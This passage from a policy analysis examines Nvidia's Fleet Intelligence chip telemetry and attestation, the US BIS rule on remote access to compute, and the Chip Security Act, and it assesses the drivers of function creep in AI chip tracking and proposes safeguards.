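Attestation supplies that proof. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and software. Nvidia describes how Fleet Intelligence does it:

1. A small program on the server, called an agent, asks the GPU for measurements of its current state.
2. The chip signs them with a certificate stored on the device, which traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
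4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built that version of the chip's basic software, and returns a pass or a fail.

The checks run daily or on demand. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered software produced the signature, but it doesn't show where the chip is. To establish location, the chip has to sign the timed reply. Otherwise a computer in Singapore could send that reply while a chip in Shenzhen signed the measurements. Signing also takes time, and if that time varied unpredictably by 10 milliseconds, the variation alone would add 1,000 kilometres of uncertainty to the location.

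Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of Nvidia chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only for the two newer ones. For a Hopper chip such as the H100, which many data centres still use, the service relies on what the agent reports. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest operator could modify that code to report false data.

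A chip that never enrols sends no data. If a neocloud bought 1,000 chips and 950 report, the other 50 may be in storage, broken or in another country. Someone still has to compare reports with sales records and visit the site. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

### What health data can reveal about the work

Telemetry is the measurements a device sends out about itself. The telemetry Fleet Intelligence collects covers power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic, errors and the condition of the links between chips. Data centre operators have good reasons to want all of this, because chips that overheat slow down and one faulty link can stall a job that hundreds of chips share.

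Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, not customers' models or documents. These measurements can still hint at what a customer is using the chips for. When thousands of chips train one large model, they repeatedly calculate in step and then pause to exchange results. Their power use rises and falls together, the links between them are busy, and the pattern may last for weeks. Chips that answer users' questions are busiest during the users' waking hours, and they tend to spend more of their time fetching data from memory than chips used for training. Mining cryptocurrency keeps the processors busy but leaves the links between them almost idle.

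Identifying jobs from such traces is an established research problem. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released labelled records of processor and GPU use from a university cluster so that researchers could compete to recognise the AI workloads behind them. A high score on one cluster may not carry over to a neocloud, where chips differ and customers have more reason to disguise their work. Identification also depends on the sampling rate. If a training cycle takes three seconds, one-minute averages hide its rise and fall but still show that the chips were busy all night.

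Large training runs are a small share of all jobs, so most alarms could be false even if the classifier has a small error rate, as in the food-aid example. Customers can also hide the pattern by running pointless calculations during the pauses. If training uses 80 per cent of full power on average, keeping the chips at full power raises the electricity bill by a quarter, which a company with a strong reason to hide its training might be willing to pay.

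Nvidia's public descriptions of Fleet Intelligence contain no plan to classify customers' workloads. But the service already collects the kinds of data a classifier would need, so adding one would mostly require writing software.

### How an optional tool became a condition

In August 2025 some American politicians wanted built-in controls on AI chips, and the proposed Chip Security Act would have required location checks. Nvidia responded to the broader idea of built-in controls in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that any hidden means of disabling a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia still defended diagnostic software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent", and said that a phone owner's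 optional "find my phone" feature was nothing like a hardware backdoor.

That December Nvidia announced software of this kind. Data centre operators could choose to install an agent that sent readings to a dashboard hosted by Nvidia, which they could use to spot hot or failing chips. The agent could read data but not change anything. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology", and did not mention smuggling or export controls.

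When the software launched, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* already described another use. It said the software could detect where chips were and might deter smugglers, though less effectively because it was optional.

In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. By then it included attestation. Nvidia also said it would gather anonymous data about faults from all users to predict failures, a second use of the readings that is close to the first.

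Bloomberg reported the next change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published on 6 November 2026, computing companies in the region reportedly had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

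Nvidia made the announcement a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about reports that the company's best chips had reached China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the package as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

### Function creep or a planned second use

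Comparing the service at its launch with the service under the new requirement shows which of the five facts changed.

| Fact | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Power, temperature, utilisation, errors, settings; reportedly location | The same, with signed proof of identity for newer chips |
| About whom | Data centres that choose to install it | Also neoclouds outside the United States, which must |
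| Who holds it | Nvidia hosts the dashboard; the customer manages the data | The same |
| Who may use it | The customer | Also BIS, through audits |
| For what | Keeping chips running efficiently | Also showing that they are where the rules allow |

The evidence that Nvidia planned a second use comes mainly from reports at the launch. If journalists knew in December 2025 that the tool could locate chips, Nvidia's engineers had presumably thought about it earlier. But part of this evidence is weak, because Tom's Hardware inferred location detection from the dashboard's "compute zones", and a zone could be just a label that the customer typed in. Nvidia describes the zones as groups of machines enrolled in the same place.

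The argument that this is function creep rests on what Nvidia told its customers. In its posts at the launch and at the general release, Nvidia described a maintenance tool and did not mention export rules. A data centre that relied on those posts would not have expected to prepare evidence for a US government audit. Checking for smuggling is therefore a secondary use relative to the declared purpose, even if Nvidia's engineers had it in mind from the start.

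It is still a poor example of creep in Koops's sense, which requires a change that people fail to notice. Nvidia announced the November requirement in a press release, and the trade press covered it the same day. The earlier condition for Southeast Asian partners fits better because it became public through a news report and applied only to companies seeking a particular status. Nvidia's product plans from 2025, or its contracts with early users such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, could show whether export checks were part of the design.

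The larger change was in consent. Nvidia has kept to the wording of its August 2025 post, because the agent is software, its users know about it, and it cannot switch a chip off. But a company that must install the agent to keep doing business with Nvidia hasn't chosen it the way a phone owner chooses "find my phone". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a reseller with a hub in Malaysia as saying that if promising to use the tool would help it get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". The neocloud's customers have even less say, because the requirement applies to the company that rents them the chips, although their work produces the readings.

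### From shipping chips to renting them

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to American export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

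Meanwhile, BIS had been looking at who owned the buyer as well as where the chip was going. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a lawyers' note from June, explains that a licence is needed to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, wherever the chips are delivered. The note advises exporters to trace a buyer's ultimate owners.

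The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends this reasoning to companies that rent computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in those same places. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

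Suppose a neocloud rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites to a firm registered in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Each site is well below the limit, but the rule adds linked sites together, and the 800 chips exceed the limit at about 12.6 million units. The arrangement therefore needs a licence. A neocloud that knew only the customer's billing address and its use at one site would miss both the parent company and the combined total.

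Data centres therefore have to check each customer's direct and indirect owners, and track how much power goes to customers with a parent in a listed country. They have to keep checking after the chips arrive, because the rule also applies if such rentals begin later. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. To rely on the exemption, a data centre will need some evidence of what its customer is computing, and a customer who wants to train a large model has an incentive to call it a recommender system. The rule thus creates a demand for information about what a chip is computing, the fourth fact about a chip, which export controls on shipping did not need.

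Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so even the exemption creates new records. The reseller Martin interviewed welcomed safeguards against "bad players" but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Some of its customers had already passed background checks and now faced another round.

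BIS calls the rental control "a logical extension of existing controls". EU legislators had similarly described wider police access to Eurodac as a development of its original purpose. BIS's argument has some force, since a ban on buying a chip achieves little if the same company can rent one instead. It also shows how far BIS's view of its controls has shifted since 2009, when it did not think its rules covered cloud computing.

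BIS introduced the rule openly. It published its reasons and will take comments until 19 January 2027. But the interim final rule took effect on publication, so companies must obey it while the comment period is still open. Morrison Foerster also finds some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, and Nvidia wants Congress to pass a law that clearly authorises the new controls.

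According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. An investigator asking who wanted the change would therefore need to look at Treasury and the council, not only at what BIS stood to gain from a wider mission.

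### Nvidia's demand for customer lists

Nvidia has reportedly begun to collect information about renters too. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that Nvidia won't allocate chips to neoclouds until they name their customers and say how much capacity each needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the details are less certain than those of the BIS rule.

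Export control is one plausible reason, because a neocloud's customer list helps Nvidia judge whether its chips will serve Chinese companies. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half. In early November, Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Checking that share requires knowing who the customers are.

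Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, and a neocloud that already has customers will use them sooner than one still looking for customers. Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, a condition unrelated to China. In August, before the BIS rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in a new partnership scheme to rent only to customers it approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals because partners resented its interference and staff worried about competition law. Nvidia said the scheme was still in place.

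The demand is hard to classify because a list of customers and their needs could serve two purposes. It would help Nvidia comply with export rules, but it would also show Nvidia which AI companies are growing and which neoclouds depend on a single client. A contract could separate the two uses by letting only compliance staff see the names and setting a date for deleting them.

Private restrictions have gone further than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that some chip sellers now refuse to supply any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese companies. For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's earlier cap would have allowed about 4,900 to serve Chinese firms, and the BIS rule allows about 760 without a licence, while these sellers allow none. Companies can send BIS their objections to its limit until January,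 but there is no comment period for a seller's refusal.

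## Which drivers would act on AI chip and compute tracking

Nvidia sets its tracking conditions by contract, so it can change or drop them when it likes. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass in December 2026, would legally require checks on exported AI chips. The bill is the closest thing to a founding law for chip tracking, and its wording is a good guide to how the tracking could spread.

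### The bill in early December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. The Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, describes the bill's aim as detecting and preventing smuggling "to unauthorized countries and end-users", which can serve as its declared purpose.

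Supporters then set out to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), circulated a report that the Senate's version would include the bill and two others on China. One would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for 18 months, and the other would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill a week later by 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

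On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills. His was the last approval the leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Bloomberg expected the final text as soon as that week. So on 4 December the Act was close to passing but not yet law.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's new interest in chip legislation to the scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal resembles one of Innes's signal crimes. It may have sped up the bills, but it didn't prompt them, because they were already in the Senate's package four months before it broke.

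The most detailed recent version of the Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga filed on 28 June for the House's defence bill. The law that Congress passes may differ from this version.

### What the Act would require and what it would permit

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". It could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for, a timed reply to a server, or anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could set different rules for different regions and companies.

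A yes or no about each chip would satisfy that duty, but Commerce's other powers go further. It "may" keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip, and it could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. The Act doesn't define "end-user", so Commerce could list either the neocloud that owns a chip or the company that rents it. Another clause suggests the renter, because it tells Commerce to look for ways to detect whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", and a company can access a chip remotely.

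Commerce would also review the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more years. Each review must examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use, and Commerce would have two years after each review to impose new requirements. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the last review could come in December 2031 and the last new requirement in December 2033. One aim of the reviews is to "ensure United States technology leadership", which is not necessarily related to smuggling.

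Two shorter clauses also leave room for expansion. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary", and the clause sets no criteria for that decision. The reports to Congress on the mechanisms may include a classified annex.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), Cotton's original text, was broader in most respects.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
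|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What each chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reveal diversion |
| Who must supply the record | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |
| Methods that later reviews must cover | Checks on workloads, ways to alter stolen chips, any other method | Ways to prevent tampering, any other method |
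| Broadest aim of those reviews | Any national security or foreign policy objective | US technology leadership |
| New requirements after a review | Compulsory if Commerce finds a suitable method | Optional |

The phrase "workload verification methods" is gone, but a check on what a chip computes could be reintroduced as "any other method" without a new law. Companies could argue in court that Congress removed the phrase on purpose. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Congress had replaced the phrase with a prohibition.

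### Limits that are weaker than they look

The Act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, and requires Commerce to keep revising the definition so that other products stay excluded. This limit matters because it leaves out gaming computers.

The limits on method are weaker. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the lobbying partner of the Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The House amendment provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a geofence or a physical change to a chip's hardware. Commerce could still require these if another rule allowed it, and it would keep all its other export-control powers. The reviews would also let it require new methods. A ban would need different words, such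 as "the Secretary may not require".

The same opening words govern chips inside the United States. The Act does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to these chips, and Commerce could compel information only about exported ones. But the clause that permits the record refers to "each such product" and does not mention exports. If an American company volunteered its data, or another office already had it, Commerce could argue that the data belonged in the same record.

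The amendment does not limit what Commerce or anyone else may use the record for, and it sets no date for deleting entries or for the powers to expire. It directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality, but only when designing the later, enhanced mechanisms. It also borrows two provisions from the 2018 export-control law. One shields much of what companies file from public disclosure, which protects trade secrets but does not stop other agencies from using the information. The other exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. The Act restores some public consultation, but only for the mechanisms, not for searches of the record.

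### The case for tracking chips

Supporters point first to the scale of smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China illegally in 2024. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

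Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators are examining whether chips were illegally rerouted, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. BIS has too few people to track such shipments by hand. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) complained that "we have no idea where they go".

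Companies can already collect much of the data. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation.

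The cost also looks modest. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 timing servers at about $25,000 a year each. At the upper end, the servers would cost $12.5 million a year, roughly the value of 350 of the 140,000 smuggled chips. This leaves out inspectors and the companies' own compliance work, but even if those cost several times as much as the servers, the total would be far below the value of the smuggled chips.

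Some supporters expect tracking to increase exports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the Act, argues that the United States can spread its technology more aggressively if it is confident that chips reach the intended buyers. The House amendment takes up this idea by letting Commerce recommend looser controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. Commerce would not have to recommend them, though the checks themselves would be compulsory.

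### The case against, from four directions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster's account and Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, both undermine "infeasible". "Untested" is harder to dismiss, because a tool that works for customers who want to find their chips may fail against a smuggler who has months to deceive it.

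The industry's deeper worry is trust. The association warned, in a statement quoted by NBC News, that a rush to legislate "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Nvidia fears that foreign customers will not distinguish a location check from a backdoor. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the defence bill without harming the chip industry. China's government has objected too, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. These objections apply much more strongly to the record than to the location check itself. The operator of a data centre in Jakarta, for example, may be willing to prove that its chips are in Indonesia but still object to an American government file naming its customers.

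Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the bill is too weak. Inspections are only one of the permitted mechanisms, and "periodic" ones would let an owner move chips before the inspectors arrived, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. Random inspections and shorter deadlines would help the Act find smuggled chips without giving anybody a new use for the data, so strengthening the system need not broaden its purpose.

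The civil-liberties objection is that a government that knows who has computing resources, and can cut them off, has power over any company, university or newspaper that depends on them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who favour regulating AI through chips, warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. They propose guardrails that include exempting small-scale computing and building procedural safeguards into every control. The Act largely exempts small-scale computing but has few procedural safeguards.

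### How tracking chips differs from tracking people

Chip owners are few and rich, unlike the drivers whom plate readers photograph, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise opposition. A neocloud that would lose $3 million a year in business can hire lawyers and lobbyists for less. The bill's history supports this prediction. Between May 2025 and June 2026, its deadline doubled, it dropped workload checks, and new requirements became optional. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

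But the companies that can resist sometimes have less to lose than those that can't. Wealthy owners therefore provide less protection as the records shift from covering chip owners to covering renters. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips and a US licence may hand over its customers' names to keep them, much as phone companies complied with the DEA's subpoenas. A small AI developer that rents 50 chips may never learn that the Commerce Department has its name.

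Foreign governments can also object, though they seldom do so on behalf of another country's motorists. An American inspector normally needs the host country's consent to enter a foreign data centre, and the House amendment requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws. A government that hosts many data centres could demand a promise about how Commerce will use the data before agreeing to cooperate.

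Customers may also switch to rival chips, though that threat is limited for now. According to the CAIS Action Fund, Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese buyers wanted an estimated 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 model. But Chinese production has been growing, and each new use of the record gives buyers another reason to switch. To address this risk, the Act requires Commerce to assess foreign chips every year and lets it waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and two further conditions hold.

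Timing checks also locate a chip only roughly, and a specialist interviewed in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that they can't show what the chip is doing. A rough location is enough for a smuggling case but of little use to a tax collector or a police officer, who would need an address. The end-user's name, rather than the location, would make the Act's record attractive to others.

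### Rating the five drivers

The ratings below assume that the Act passes in roughly its June form and that Commerce creates the optional record.

| Driver | Rating | Main reason | Likeliest next expansion | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Weak | Timing servers and software are cheap beside the chips | The same servers check other exported electronics | Commerce pays a vendor per check |
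| Stored data that is cheap to query | Strong | One searchable file, with no use or retention limit | The Treasury searches it for sanctions cases | A data-sharing agreement, or logins for staff outside BIS |
| Agencies with an interest in a wider mission | Moderate | Security officials want wider controls, but BIS is short of staff | Commerce uses the record to look for large training runs abroad | A budget request that cites training runs |
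| Adjacent threats | Strong | Renting and dangerous uses closely resemble smuggling | Checks on who rents a chip and what it computes | An annual review that discusses workloads |
| Weak public visibility | Moderate | The rules will be public, but searches of the record may not be | Unannounced searches on behalf of other agencies | Reports to Congress with no count of searches by purpose |

Sunk investment rates as a weak driver because an agency that wanted its own timing system could afford one. The main expense is the chips, which their owners have already bought, and nobody would build a second set just to monitor the first. Vendors could still push for more checks. GeoComply, which sells location verification, signed a letter supporting the Act, and ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* presents such verification as the solution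 to smuggling. Pressure from vendors would matter more if Commerce paid for each check.

The rating for stored data depends almost entirely on whether Commerce creates the record. At a kilobyte per chip, a file on 5 million chips would be 5 gigabytes, and a clerk could match its end-users against another agency's list in minutes. Without the record, the data would stay with Nvidia and the data centres, and each new user of the data would have to ask them for it, so this driver would rate moderate at most. Commerce's decision on the record may therefore matter more than its choice between inspections and timing checks.

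Agencies have different incentives to expand tracking. BIS lacks the staff for its present work and has good reason to refuse more without funding, as Wilson's theory would predict. But other parts of the government have shown interest in wider controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access, and Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it set up to test AI models. Because the Act gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce and not to BIS, the centre could use the record without an agreement between departments.

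Adjacent threats have already widened the controls from shipments to owners and then to renters, each time for a reason that followed from the one before. Failed location checks could add to the pressure, consistent with Innes's remark that failure legitimates expansion. If Commerce checked a million chips a day and bad connections caused 1 in 10,000 compliant chips to fail, it would get about 100 false alarms a day, far more than a small bureau could investigate. Power and utilisation readings would help to sort them, since a chip that is still running its usual job has probably not just been smuggled to China.

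Weak visibility gets a middling rating because chip companies, foreign governments and the trade press will read every new rule but will not see searches of the record. If the classified annex describes how Commerce uses the record, most members of Congress may not see those searches either.

### Five candidates for the next expansion

The first new use we expect is sanctions enforcement. The Treasury enforces financial sanctions, and a list of foreign companies with advanced computing power would help it find businesses that sanctioned people own through front companies. Legal objections would be weak because the Act doesn't limit how the record can be used, and few people would defend the targets. If Commerce creates the record, we predict that within two years Treasury staff will use its location and end-user entries on foreign data centres in sanctions cases unrelated to chip smuggling.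 Many people would welcome this, but it would still be a secondary use, and Congress should decide openly whether to allow it.

Tax and competition cases are much less likely to drive an expansion. An official who suspects a company has hidden chips from the tax authorities can demand its accounts, and a competition lawyer who wants Nvidia's market share can demand its sales figures. The record would save them only a little time, so *b*, the value of the new use, is small. The record could still be used in such cases once outside staff have logins.

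Tracking domestic chips would meet stronger resistance, because their owners include the largest American companies. A register of computing power inside the United States would also raise the civil-liberties objection most directly. Congress would probably have to vote on a compulsory register. A voluntary one is more plausible, particularly if participating data centres got faster approval for their exports.

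Checks on large training runs are a stronger candidate. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is

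10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000

A record of locations and end-users would show which foreign sites have 29,000 H100s or their equivalent, narrowing the search to a short list. It would not show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, so an official who began with the list would soon want workload data too. Checks on training runs are therefore the expansion most likely to lead to a further expansion.

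Treaty verification would place the greatest demands on the tracking data. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, that developers keep enough records to prove how they trained it, and that inspectors follow the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limits on training that countries would verify by tracking chips and checking their use. The hardest part of any such scheme is finding the chips that companies sold before it began, and the Act's record would provide a starting point for that search.

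The record would be only a partial start for a treaty, however, because it need not include chips in the United States, and no other country would open its data centres to a treaty that exempted American ones. China would also hesitate to rely on a record that the US government had built to keep chips away from it. A treaty would therefore need a new law and a new body to hold the data. This makes it unlikely that the record would come to be used for a treaty without anyone noticing, even if the stakes are higher than for any other candidate use.

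### Weakening the pull of stored data

Commerce could keep records only of chips that fail their checks. A timing server would report only whether a chip had passed, and Commerce would add the chip to its file if it failed for more than, say, a week without explanation. If 1 per cent of a million chips did so in a year, the file would hold 10,000 entries. Nobody could browse the other 990,000 chips or match their users against another agency's list. The Act should also limit the file's use to enforcing export controls on chips, and set a date for deleting the entries of chips whose failures turn out to be innocent.

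This would keep investigators from spotting patterns among chips that all pass their checks. A shell company in Malaysia could buy 10,000 GPUs through several distributors, pass every check, and then disappear along with its logs. Investigators would then need records of its earlier purchases. American exporters already have to keep their records for five years, so the Commerce Department could ask Nvidia about a named company. But each request might take days, which is enough time for smugglers to move a crate of chips.

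It is also awkward for Nvidia alone to hold the evidence while investigators are asking how its chips reached China. A separate body could store a sealed copy of the passing records and release entries in response to written requests that name a company or a chip. It would need to be independent of Commerce. It would add to the cost of enforcement, but the file would be small, and most of the money would go to staff who examine requests.

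### Closing the list of threats

The most useful way to guard against adjacent threats is to change the wording of the reviews. Congress could replace "any other method" with a closed list of methods, define the end-user as the company that controls the chip, and turn the clause on kill switches into a ban. Congress would then have to vote separately on checks on renters or workloads, and supporters of those checks would have to show why existing powers were not enough. Engineers could reinforce the rule by making the software that answers timing checks unable to send anything else. Fleet Intelligence already collects the readings that a workload check would need, but adding such a check to a separate location tool would require an update that every data centre could see.

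Enforcement would be slower. The Chip Security Act had spent 19 months in Congress by early December 2026. If smugglers found a way around the listed methods and Congress took another 19 months to respond, about 220,000 chips could reach China in that time at the 2024 smuggling rate. That is an upper limit on the effect of the delay, since no single method would stop all smuggling. Congress could shorten the delay by letting Commerce use an unlisted method for up to a year, with the permission lapsing unless Congress voted to extend it. The exception should cover only methods of finding diverted chips, because otherwise the first emergency would let Commerce use methods that read what lawful chips compute.

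A ban on kill switches would also rule out what might be the only remedy once a stolen chip is running in Shenzhen. American inspectors can't seize it there, and a location check can only confirm that it has gone. But a kill switch would also let a future government, or a hacker who obtained the key, shut down a lawful data centre in Malaysia. Buyers aware of that risk would have a strong reason to wait for Huawei's next chip.
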